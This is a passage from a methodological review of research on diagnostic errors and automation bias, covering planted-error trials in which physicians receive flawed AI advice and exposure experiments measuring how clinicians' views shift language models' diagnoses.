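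A gap in knowledge can also look like premature closure, because nobody can consider a disease they do not know or cannot recognise. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) gave 88 students in Munich eight cases of breathlessness, tracked which information each student opened, and asked for a written explanation of every diagnosis. One student saw a laboratory result that indicates tuberculosis, could not remember which pathogen it meant, and answered "infection". Without the explanation, a reviewer might have concluded that the student had stopped thinking too soon.

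The students made 304 errors in 704 attempts. Braun and colleagues attributed 40% of them to inadequate knowledge or skills, such as misreading an electrocardiogram, and only 10% to premature closure. They suggest that Graber and colleagues, who had less information about how the physicians reasoned, may have mistaken some knowledge gaps for other faults. But practising specialists know more than students, so both sets of figures could be roughly right for the people studied.

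A researcher studying AI needs to know whether physicians miss a condition because they never learned to recognise it or because they stopped looking. Seeing the condition in the assistant's list may help those who never learned to recognise it. Those who stopped looking need a reason to reopen the case, and an assistant that repeats their diagnosis will not provide one.

### What a second look changes

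Asking people to look again can test the two explanations. A second look should correct many of their errors if they went wrong by committing too soon, but few if they lacked the knowledge.

The most encouraging results come from *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013). Nine kidney specialists with more than ten years' experience and six trainees gave a first diagnosis for each of ten cases from a brief description. They then received the remaining findings and were told to analyse them by weighing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis in half the cases, and by drawing a diagnostic scheme in the other half. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6%, and the trainees' from 40.0% to 70.0%. Nearly all the changes in diagnosis were from wrong to right.

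But the participants received new findings along with the instructions, and no group got the findings alone. The specialists also failed to draw a scheme in 70% of the cases that called for one, yet their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two methods. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the new findings.

Without new findings, the gain is much smaller. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues recruited 167 senior residents and practising physicians who had just sat the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. For each of eight difficult cases, the physicians wrote down a diagnosis as quickly as they could and then went back to the case. Accuracy scores rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some physicians had to list findings that supported their diagnosis, some had to list findings that contradicted it, some had to list both, and the rest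 got no instructions. The researchers thought that confronting physicians with more of the evidence might help more, but the groups did not differ significantly.

More elaborate procedures may do better. Mamede and colleagues cite several experiments in which structured reflection improved physicians' accuracy, especially on cases that were not straightforward. The physicians looked for evidence for and against their first diagnosis, then did the same for each plausible alternative before deciding. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) belongs to this line of work. But researchers told these physicians to reflect, and in practice physicians have to notice for themselves that a case needs it.

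In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues had 47 residents diagnose 16 cases, then asked them to reconsider every diagnosis carefully and either keep it or change it. The residents changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses. They had some sense of where they had gone wrong, because the diagnoses they changed had been less accurate to begin with. But if partly correct answers count as wrong, they corrected only 16 of the 436 diagnoses that were wrong at first, and they changed 3 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

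That figure shows how easily researchers could mistake an expert's own persistence for an effect of the assistant. Suppose that in a trial with AI, 97% of the physicians who start with a wrong diagnosis still have a wrong one after the assistant agrees with them. This would be little evidence that the agreement had a powerful effect, because about 96% of the wrong diagnoses in Monteiro and colleagues' study, which involved no AI, also went uncorrected.

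The baseline has to come from the same kinds of people and cases as the rest of the study, not from these numbers, because the balance between rescues and harmful switches varies. It was about five to one in Monteiro and colleagues' study. In *Blink or Think*, Hess, Lipner and colleagues (2014) used keystroke records from 500 residents taking a real certification exam. The residents changed 12% of their answers, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as the reverse. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, participants kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they changed it, rescues were no more likely than harmful switches. Making them list more alternatives did not help them correct their errors.

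On the whole, these results suggest that many wrong first answers come from missing knowledge, since people correct so few of them on a second look at the same information. They do not rule out early commitment. Monteiro and colleagues' residents spent an average of 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. Half of them could see only the main complaint and a photograph on the second pass, which may explain some of the difference. But someone already sure of a diagnosis will also put little effort into a second look, so a failure to correct an error might itself be a sign of premature closure.

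### From students to experts

Al Essa and colleagues note that their students' pattern of errors resembles what earlier studies found in residents. This gives some reason to expect distracting findings to mislead experts too, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much, or how reading time will change. The students scored only 0.27 even without a distraction, so they had little knowledge to help them resist one. An experienced physician might notice that the prostate cancer does not fit the liver findings and slow down to work out why, which would reverse the effect on reading time.

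Experience does not remove the problem, though. Bass and colleagues' specialists did no better than the trainees on their first diagnoses. Braun and colleagues suggest that premature closure becomes more dominant as expertise grows, but they base this partly on comparing their own students with the specialists studied by Graber and colleagues, whose errors came from a different source. Premature closure can also account for a larger share of errors without becoming more frequent. If a group makes 40 errors from missing knowledge and 10 from premature closure, premature closure accounts for 20% of the total. If training cuts the knowledge errors to 5, that share rises to 67%, even though premature closure still causes 10 errors.

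Students are therefore useful for checking that a vignette misleads people and that the software captures the effect, but the size of the baseline has to be measured in experts.

### What to record before any advice appears

Researchers should record the expert's first answer, their confidence in it and the time they took, all before the expert sees any advice. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues used a suitable design to study reflection. Students gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each of 12 images of skin conditions. One group then reflected on the cases while the other spent the time on an unrelated task, and everyone gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating. The comparison group lets a researcher separate the effect of reflection from the effect of being asked twice.

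The first answer should include the alternatives the expert is considering and the tests they would order. A physician who writes "heart failure, possibly a clot" and orders a scan has not settled on a diagnosis, even though their leading diagnosis matches that of a colleague who writes only "heart failure". The software should lock the answer on submission so that nobody can revise it after reading the assistant's reply.

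Confidence ratings taken before the assistant responds distinguish experts who give the same answer. Suppose two physicians both write "heart failure", one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%, and both keep that diagnosis after the assistant agrees. If both now report 95%, only the first has become more confident, by 40 percentage points. Without the earlier ratings, a researcher might credit the assistant with both physicians' high confidence.

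Time is the hardest of the three to interpret, because an expert who recognises a familiar disease is also quick and confident. A short reading time suggests premature closure only when compared with a baseline, such as the time similar experts take on the same case without the misleading cue. Recording the time spent on each screen also helps, because the total doesn't show whether the expert hurried through the findings that mattered.

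Asking for a first answer may change the final one, because people may defend a diagnosis more firmly once they have written it down. To check for this in the baseline, a researcher can have a randomly chosen group work through the same cases and give only a final diagnosis, then compare the two groups' final diagnoses. Whether writing down a first answer protects people from an assistant's mistakes is a separate question about the order of answering.

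## Measuring how far the AI moves the expert

Because agreement alone doesn't show that an assistant influenced a physician, researchers plant errors in the assistant's advice and choose at random which physicians see them. If physicians who see a particular mistake then make it more often than similar physicians who don't see it, the advice must have influenced them.

### How a planted-error trial works

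The researchers start by choosing cases with a confirmed diagnosis. The cases should be hard enough that physicians want help, but not so hard that nearly everyone gets them wrong, because physicians who start with a wrong answer can't be led away from the correct one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant without planting errors, but it shows how much work this selection takes. Four physicians each reviewed at least 50 of 105 cases based on real patients, avoided the simple and the very rare ones, and settled on six. The cases had never been released publicly, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

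Next the researchers write the wrong advice, which has to be wrong enough to change the score and plausible enough that a careful physician might accept it. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an example from a trial in Pakistan. The patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerves fail to activate muscles properly. The planted advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

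A computer then randomly assigns each physician to flawed advice or to a comparison group. It can also vary which cases contain the errors, so that some physicians see a given case with the error and others see it without. This keeps differences in case difficulty from looking like an effect of the advice.

Finally, raters score the answers without knowing which advice the physician saw. Otherwise they might be harsher on an answer that repeats an error they recognise. Goh and colleagues' raters gave points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for the final diagnosis and for the next steps. They gave no points for an incorrect diagnosis but did not penalise sound reasoning about it. Such a score can understate the harm from bad advice, because a physician who adopts the wrong diagnosis can still earn points by arguing well for it.

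The advice is fixed before the physician starts, so the physician's first answer (E0) cannot affect it. This isolates the advice's influence on the physician, and any difference in final answers (E1) between the randomised groups must come from the advice. The design is less realistic than an ordinary conversation, in which advice adapts to what the expert types. Physicians might find it harder to resist an assistant that has adopted their own mistake than one that presents someone else's.

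### Flawed advice for trained physicians

The trial in Pakistan is the most direct test with a language model. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and everyone could also use conventional resources.

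| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was twice the average. Doubling the unadjusted gaps gives about 23 points for the reasoning score and 29 for the top diagnosis. On that estimate, physicians got the top diagnosis right in roughly 62% of the cases where their advice was flawed.

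Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and this dilutes the effect further. If the errors harmed only those who consulted it, the gap in top diagnoses among them would be about 41 points per flawed case (29 ÷ 0.7).

Both estimates assume that the errors had no effect on the other three cases. Doubling overstates the effect if a physician who caught the assistant inventing a muscle test began to distrust its sound advice too and did worse on those cases. It understates the effect if catching the error made the physician more careful on every case. Comparing the flawed cases directly with the same cases in the other group would avoid this assumption, and planted-error trials should report that comparison alongside the average.

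The scores also varied more with flawed advice, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points instead of 19.7. One would expect this if the errors badly misled physicians in some cases and had no effect in others. The average loss of 23 points per flawed case probably does not describe many individual answers.

The result shows that these physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show that the training was useless because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and physicians without the course might have done even worse.

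### Earlier trials with images

Two widely cited trials from 2023 used systems unlike a conversational assistant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An image-reading model gave a rating for each disease.

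The researchers had trained some of the models to be biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another was biased toward predicting heart failure in overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). About half of the participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. For a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as body fat or low bone density, which the researchers expected to reveal the bias.

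The Hospitalist reports that participants were right in 73% of their judgements without AI. A standard model raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. Healthcare Dive notes that the heatmaps' improvement of about two points with the biased model was not statistically significant.

The biased predictions removed about half of the clinicians' advantage over chance. Each judgement was whether a patient had a given disease, so a coin toss would be right half the time. The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 23 points above that, and the biased predictions lowered it by 11 points. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

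The other trial used an entirely simulated AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The suggestions were all correct in the first ten cases and deliberately wrong in 12 of the next 40.

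| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

We can't predict from either trial how physicians respond to current language models, because a heatmap or a BI-RADS category doesn't give physicians an argument to weigh or discuss. The trials are still useful because they differ from each other, and from Qazi and colleagues' trial, in ways that show how design choices affect the result.

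### Choosing the comparison

The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists looks far worse than the 11-point loss in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, but the two figures answer different questions. Jabbour and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, and that gap has two parts:

(right advice − wrong advice) = (right advice − no advice) + (no advice − wrong advice).

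The first part is the benefit of good advice and the second is the harm of bad advice. For the models without heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the two parts were 2.9 and 11.3 points, a total of 14.2. The 60 points cannot be divided this way because the radiologists did not read the mammograms unaided. If the inexperienced readers would have been right half the time alone, good suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and bad ones lowered it by about as much. If they would have been right only a quarter of the time, good suggestions raised it by about 55 points and bad ones lowered it by about 5. Qazi and colleagues' trial also lacks an unaided baseline, since everyone could consult some version of the AI.

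An unaided reading also prevents researchers from counting an expert's own mistakes as automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong, so only 12 had gone from right to wrong.

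At most 39 of the 120 readings can have come from pathologists who were right unaided, so those 12 are at least 31% of the readings in which a pathologist could have given up a correct diagnosis for the AI's error. The share who matched the error and the share who abandoned a correct answer are both worth reporting, but only the second resembles a harmful switch.

When the same person answers before and after seeing advice, the second answer may change simply because the person thought again. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an assistant's answer with passages from the sources it cited, and could revise. The assistant's errors were ones the model actually made, not ones planted for the study. Accuracy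 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 110 times and from the right answer to a wrong one 23 times. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of thinking again.

Thinking again probably doesn't explain the rescues. The physicians corrected 51% of their wrong first answers, while Monteiro and colleagues' residents, who had no advice, corrected fewer than 4% on a second look. The cause of the harmful switches is less clear. The reported counts imply that 17 of the 23 followed wrong advice, and that in the other six the physician abandoned a correct answer that the assistant had also given. Perhaps the physicians in those six cases misread something or talked themselves out of the answer, but they were not copying the assistant.

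The order in which experts work with and without AI can be a problem too. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes a study in which ten experienced breast-screening readers in England's health service read mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results from the full paper, published in July 2026. The readers saw 60 cases unaided, then saw them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, dropped from 71% to 39%. They also looked at those images slightly less.

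A missing mark can therefore do great harm, and trials that plant only wrong diagnoses will not detect it. These were omission errors, like that of the physician in the heart-failure case who stopped considering a clot because the assistant ranked it low. Wrong marks had no such effect. When the AI flagged healthy tissue, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% unaided. They may have found it easy to dismiss a mark they could inspect. But every reader worked unaided first and with AI second, so a general reluctance to call women back in the second round could explain both results. Reversing the order for half the readers would have tested this.

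### How often the advice is wrong

Experiments plant errors far more often than a system good enough to use would make them. Half of the recommendations were flawed in Qazi and colleagues' treatment group, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The lung pathology model was wrong in 2.3% of readings. At that rate, a trial with 44 physicians and six cases each would yield about six flawed recommendations, too few to measure their effect on the physicians.

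A high error rate makes the effect of each error measurable, but it also changes whether the advice appears to help overall. Chanda and colleagues' physicians adopted the assistant's answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. They abandoned their own answer in 35% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Apply those two rates to 100 invented cases in which physicians start out right 70 times, regardless of the quality of the advice:

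| Share of advice that is wrong | Rescues | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 2 |
| 30% | 13 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 12 |

The physicians behave the same way in every row, but the assistant goes from very helpful to harmful, and it becomes harmful when a little over 40% of its advice is wrong. The average result of a planted-error trial is therefore weak evidence about whether a hospital should use the system. The rates of rescue and harmful switching apply better to other settings, and a hospital could combine them with its own system's error rate.

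Trial results do not fully carry over to practice. Physicians who see an obvious mistake in every second case may become suspicious, so a trial may understate how readily they would follow a rare error in routine work. They may hardly check a system that has been right for months.

A reader who sees a wrong suggestion early may write off the system, and the trial will then measure a distrust that wouldn't arise in normal use. Dratsch and colleagues dealt with this by starting with ten correct suggestions. But such a run also misleads participants about the later suggestions. Someone with no prior view of the system who recognised all ten as correct could reasonably put the chance that the next was correct at about 92%, using the standard formula of successes plus one divided by trials plus two. In the remaining cases, 70% of the suggestions were correct.

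### Whether anyone has to look

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians decided whether to consult the AI's recommendations, as they would at work. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the AI's suggestion came with every mammogram. An optional design like the first measures the effect of making an assistant available. That effect will usually be smaller than the effect of reading the assistant's output, which a compulsory design measures, because some people never look when they have the choice.

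When physicians in a trial can choose whether to consult the assistant, it is safer to compare the full randomised groups and then, if needed, divide the difference by the share who consulted it, as in the estimate of 41 points above. Comparing physicians who consulted the assistant with those who did not loses the benefit of randomisation, because physicians probably look more often when a case puzzles them, and they would do worse on those cases with or without advice. Researchers should log each consultation and its timing, because a physician who opens the recommendation before reading the laboratory results is using it differently from one who checks it at the end.

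### The case made for a wrong answer

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer, which may help a physician catch an error or may make the error more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist read 20 cases, with the model's mistakes left in.

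Step-by-step reasoning helped most, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and the ranked list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Radiologists also agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses most often when they saw the ranked list. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, they still gave it in 63% of cases where the explanation was sound and 80% of cases where the explanation was also wrong. With the other two formats, they gave the model's wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time.

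This is uncomfortable, because the physician in the heart-failure case received a ranked list, and many clinicians would consider that good practice. A ranked list is supposed to keep alternatives in view, but it may also make the top item look as if it has already been chosen over them.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the model made different mistakes in different formats. Its leading diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases in the list format, 5 in the plain format and 4 with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists may have followed the list more often because its extra errors were more tempting. They also gave no answer before seeing the model's, so some of the matches could be mistakes they would have made alone. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though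 this also removed the cases where the formats could differ most. A planted-error trial could settle this by attaching the same wrong diagnosis to each format.

Citations have a similar double effect. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each cited passage supported the assistant's answer.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted the assistant's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
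| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were good at ignoring a wrong answer presented without support. When a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they abandoned a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice when this was so.

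The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the assistant's answer. The citations may have led physicians to defer, or physicians who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them.

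The planted ALS diagnosis shows why researchers need to describe in detail the errors they introduce. It conflicted with an antibody result the physicians could see and relied on a test they could not find, so an attentive reader had two chances to catch it. Errors that misread an ambiguous finding might mislead more people, while a typical mistake by a current model might be subtler or easier to spot. Researchers could ask a separate group of physicians to rate how plausible each error is before the trial, which would at least make results comparable.

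### How much experience protects

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. The breast-screening readers who missed cancers that the AI had not marked had a median of 14 years' experience.

An experienced reader is more likely to know the answer to begin with, and may also be less willing to give it up. These effects need to be measured separately, because final accuracy combines them. Suppose, for illustration, that novices initially know the answer in 40% of cases and specialists in 90%, and that wrong advice makes both groups abandon a correct answer half the time. Novices would end up right in 20% of cases and specialists in 45%, close to the results for mammograms, even though the specialists were no better at resisting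 the advice. Only a record of readers' answers before they saw the advice could distinguish this from real resistance.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded how 28 physicians' diagnoses changed as they saw more of an AI's output. The physicians were at four levels, from those who had just finished residency to consultants in blood diseases. For each of five cases, they gave a diagnosis, answered again after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten suggestions, and answered a third time after seeing its reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved significantly, but specialists did not. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve, and some got worse. With only seven physicians at each level, the study provides little evidence about which level was best at resisting wrong suggestions.

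Distrust may not protect experts either. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts considered machine advice lower in quality but made about as many errors as non-experts when it was wrong. However, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more false agreement among non-specialists and junior trainees. Expertise seems to reduce errors after bad advice, partly because experts have more correct answers to start with, but no study here found a level of experience at which bad advice had no effect.

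### Good advice that goes unused

Some physicians seem to gain little from good AI advice. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work on up to six cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

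The physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%, so the trial does not quite support the common reading that they ignored a better diagnostician. The researchers obtained those answers with a prompt they had refined, while the physicians typed their own questions. Of the 25 physicians in the model group, 8 had used a language model at most once before. Some may have asked narrow questions, or mentioned a diagnosis they suspected and had the model repeat it. Sánchez notes that the proposed explanations, including physicians' dismissal of correct suggestions, remain untested. The trial also did not fix the advice in advance, so it cannot separate the expert's influence on the model from the model's influence on the expert.

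Later results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials. In one, from 2025, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients, though the physicians took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Physicians with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial.

Chanda and colleagues offer clearer evidence of unused advice, because every physician saw the assistant's answer. In 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where the physician was wrong and the assistant right, the physician did not adopt the correction. The same group accepted 35% of the assistant's bad corrections.

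Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers also showed both failures, following the AI too often when it was wrong and not often enough when it was right. Their accuracy, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set, was about 62% overall. They would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion without looking at the mammogram.

Both failures could have the same explanation. Physicians differ in how readily they change their answer and in how well they can tell good advice from bad. Someone who can't tell the difference has to treat all advice alike. If they move 30% of the way toward every recommendation, which is roughly the typical weight of advice, they give good recommendations too little weight and bad ones too much. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could tell the difference to some extent, since they changed their answer in 64% of the cases where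 they should have and in 35% of those where they should not have. But that gap may partly reflect confidence, because people are probably less sure of a wrong first answer and would give it up more easily whatever the advice.

Sánchez hypothesizes that discrimination is limited because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it. This would explain why AI has helped more reliably in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, although the breast-screening readers had no mark to check when the AI missed a cancer. The hypothesis does not by itself predict whether a physician who can't check the advice will accept or ignore it. That may depend on how confident they are and how much they trust the source.

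On this account, making physicians less ready to change their answers reduces harmful switches but also prevents rescues. For example, an on-screen warning might make them half as likely to change their answer after any advice, right or wrong. If half the advice is wrong, as in the last row of the earlier table, the warning would prevent about 6 harmful switches and about 5 rescues per 100 cases. If a tenth of it is wrong, the warning would prevent about one harmful switch and nearly 9 rescues. A planted-error trial could therefore make a blanket warning look useful when it would do harm in practice. Any trial of a nudge, meaning a prompt or layout change that encourages more careful use without restricting anyone, needs to count the rescues the nudge prevents and the time it takes. A good nudge would reduce harmful switches while preserving most rescues, which requires helping physicians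 recognise which advice is wrong.

### Why the expert moved

A planted-error trial can establish that advice changed the expert's answer, but several processes can produce the same change. One is anchoring, which can happen if a physician reads "ALS" before the antibody result. Whether advice can anchor an expert depends on when it appears. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had already answered before they saw the assistant's reply, so if anything anchored them, it was their own first answer, and the reply was later evidence. Trials that vary who answers first directly test the effect of this order.

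Persuasion, by contrast, works through the content of the advice. A physician may not be attached to the first diagnosis they read but still find the invented muscle test convincing. To isolate persuasion, a trial could give everyone the same wrong diagnosis at the same moment and vary only the argument for it. If the diagnosis does as much harm without an argument as with one, the argument does not add to the harm.

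Some of the movement may also be reasonable trust. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, so it was sensible for them to defer. They were wrong about the system because the researchers had shown them ten correct suggestions in a row and then changed its reliability. People also trust human experts this way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

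Telling participants the system's true error rate would help separate trust from bias. If a radiologist knows that 30% of the suggestions are wrong, a researcher can compare the radiologist's deference with the Bayesian standard and treat only the excess as over-reliance. Without that information, calling every harmful switch automation bias assumes that the expert should have known better. Whether they should have depends on what they had reason to believe about the assistant and whether the case contained enough evidence to show that the suggestion was wrong.

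## Measuring how far the expert moves the AI

To isolate the expert's influence on the model, researchers run an exposure experiment. They compare the model's blind answer to a case (M0) with its answer to the same case after it reads a clinician's view (M1). That view is a fixed text, and no live expert takes part, so any systematic difference between the blind and exposed answers must come from the text.

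### How an exposure experiment works

Lopez and colleagues began with 78 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. A clinician excluded 17, mostly because nobody could have reached the diagnosis from the opening presentation. The researchers cut off each of the other 61 before the physicians in the record began discussing the case.

They then prepared two versions of a clinician's view. The expert version listed the diagnoses that the published physicians had considered, including the correct one, and the tests and consultations that led to it. The misleading version deleted the correct diagnosis without replacing it, and swapped the next steps for ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. It did not argue for any particular wrong disease. It represents a clinician who has not thought of the answer, like the physician in the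 heart-failure case, whose message never mentioned a clot.

The researchers tested 21 configurations of eight models. Many differed only in their reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem in text before it answers. Each configuration answered every case 20 times alone, 20 times after the expert view and 20 times after the misleading one. This produced 3,660 answers per configuration, too many to score by hand, so GPT-5.1 scored them and a clinician checked its accuracy.

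Repeated sampling averages out a model's run-to-run variation, but it doesn't add cases. Suppose 65% of answers include the correct diagnosis. The standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points if all 1,220 answers (20 for each of 61 cases) were independent, and about 6 points with only 61 independent answers. Answers to the same case resemble each other, so the real uncertainty about a single rate lies somewhere between. Comparing the same cases with and without the clinician's view recovers some precision. Lopez and colleagues' statistical model let cases differ in difficulty but not in how strongly the clinician's view affected them, so their significance tests are more reliable for these 61 cases than for new ones.

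### What the clinician's view changed

On average, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often after the expert view and 5.4 points less often after the misleading view, but the effects varied widely between models. All 21 configurations improved after the expert view, with gains ranging from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 44.2 for a Qwen3 model without reasoning. The loss after the misleading view was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Every configuration also listed the correct diagnosis first more often after the expert view, and 13 did so less often after the misleading view.

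A list can do harm just by leaving out the correct diagnosis. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for three to seven diagnoses, so each one the model copies from the list takes a place that the correct one might have had. Lopez and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The two averages don't compare benefit and harm fairly, because the expert view states the right diagnosis while the misleading view only omits it. A clinician who insisted on a specific wrong disease would probably do more damage. The share of clinicians who must be right for exposure to improve the models' lists is therefore probably higher than the earlier estimate of about one in five.

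Some models may have seen these published cases in training. That would help them keep the correct diagnosis despite a misleading view, so the measured harm could be too small. Lopez and colleagues compared cases from before and after each model's training cutoff and found that the models did not do consistently better on the older ones.

### Real clinicians' lists

The researchers wrote those views themselves, so they also gave GPT-4o 92 lists that 28 real clinicians had submitted in the trial by Everett and colleagues. This is the comparison in which the overlap in diagnoses rose by 71 points. The share of answers with at least three of the clinician's next steps rose almost as much, from 12.6% to 75.2%.

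In 25 of the 92 submissions, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and omitted steps needed to reach it. How those 25 submissions affected GPT-4o depended almost entirely on the case.

| Case | Submissions that missed the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis included, model alone | After the clinician's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 77.5% |
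| 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 90% | 2.2% |

Together, these answers included the correct diagnosis 96% of the time before exposure and 61% afterward. Case 6 accounts for about nine tenths of the loss. Without that case, real clinicians' mistakes would have appeared to barely affect GPT-4o. Case 6 was the only one the model sometimes missed before exposure, which suggests that it was the hardest.

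Good lists had little chance to help, because GPT-4o already included the correct diagnosis every time in five of the six cases. In case 6, they raised inclusion from 90% to 98%, but the increase was not statistically significant. An exposure experiment needs cases where the model's baseline accuracy leaves room for both improvement and decline.

### Harmful next steps

A wrong plan can hurt a patient even if the diagnosis is right. Clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to rate the worst harm each misleading next step could plausibly cause, and they rated the harm as mild or worse for 246 steps. The table gives averages across the 21 configurations.

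| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

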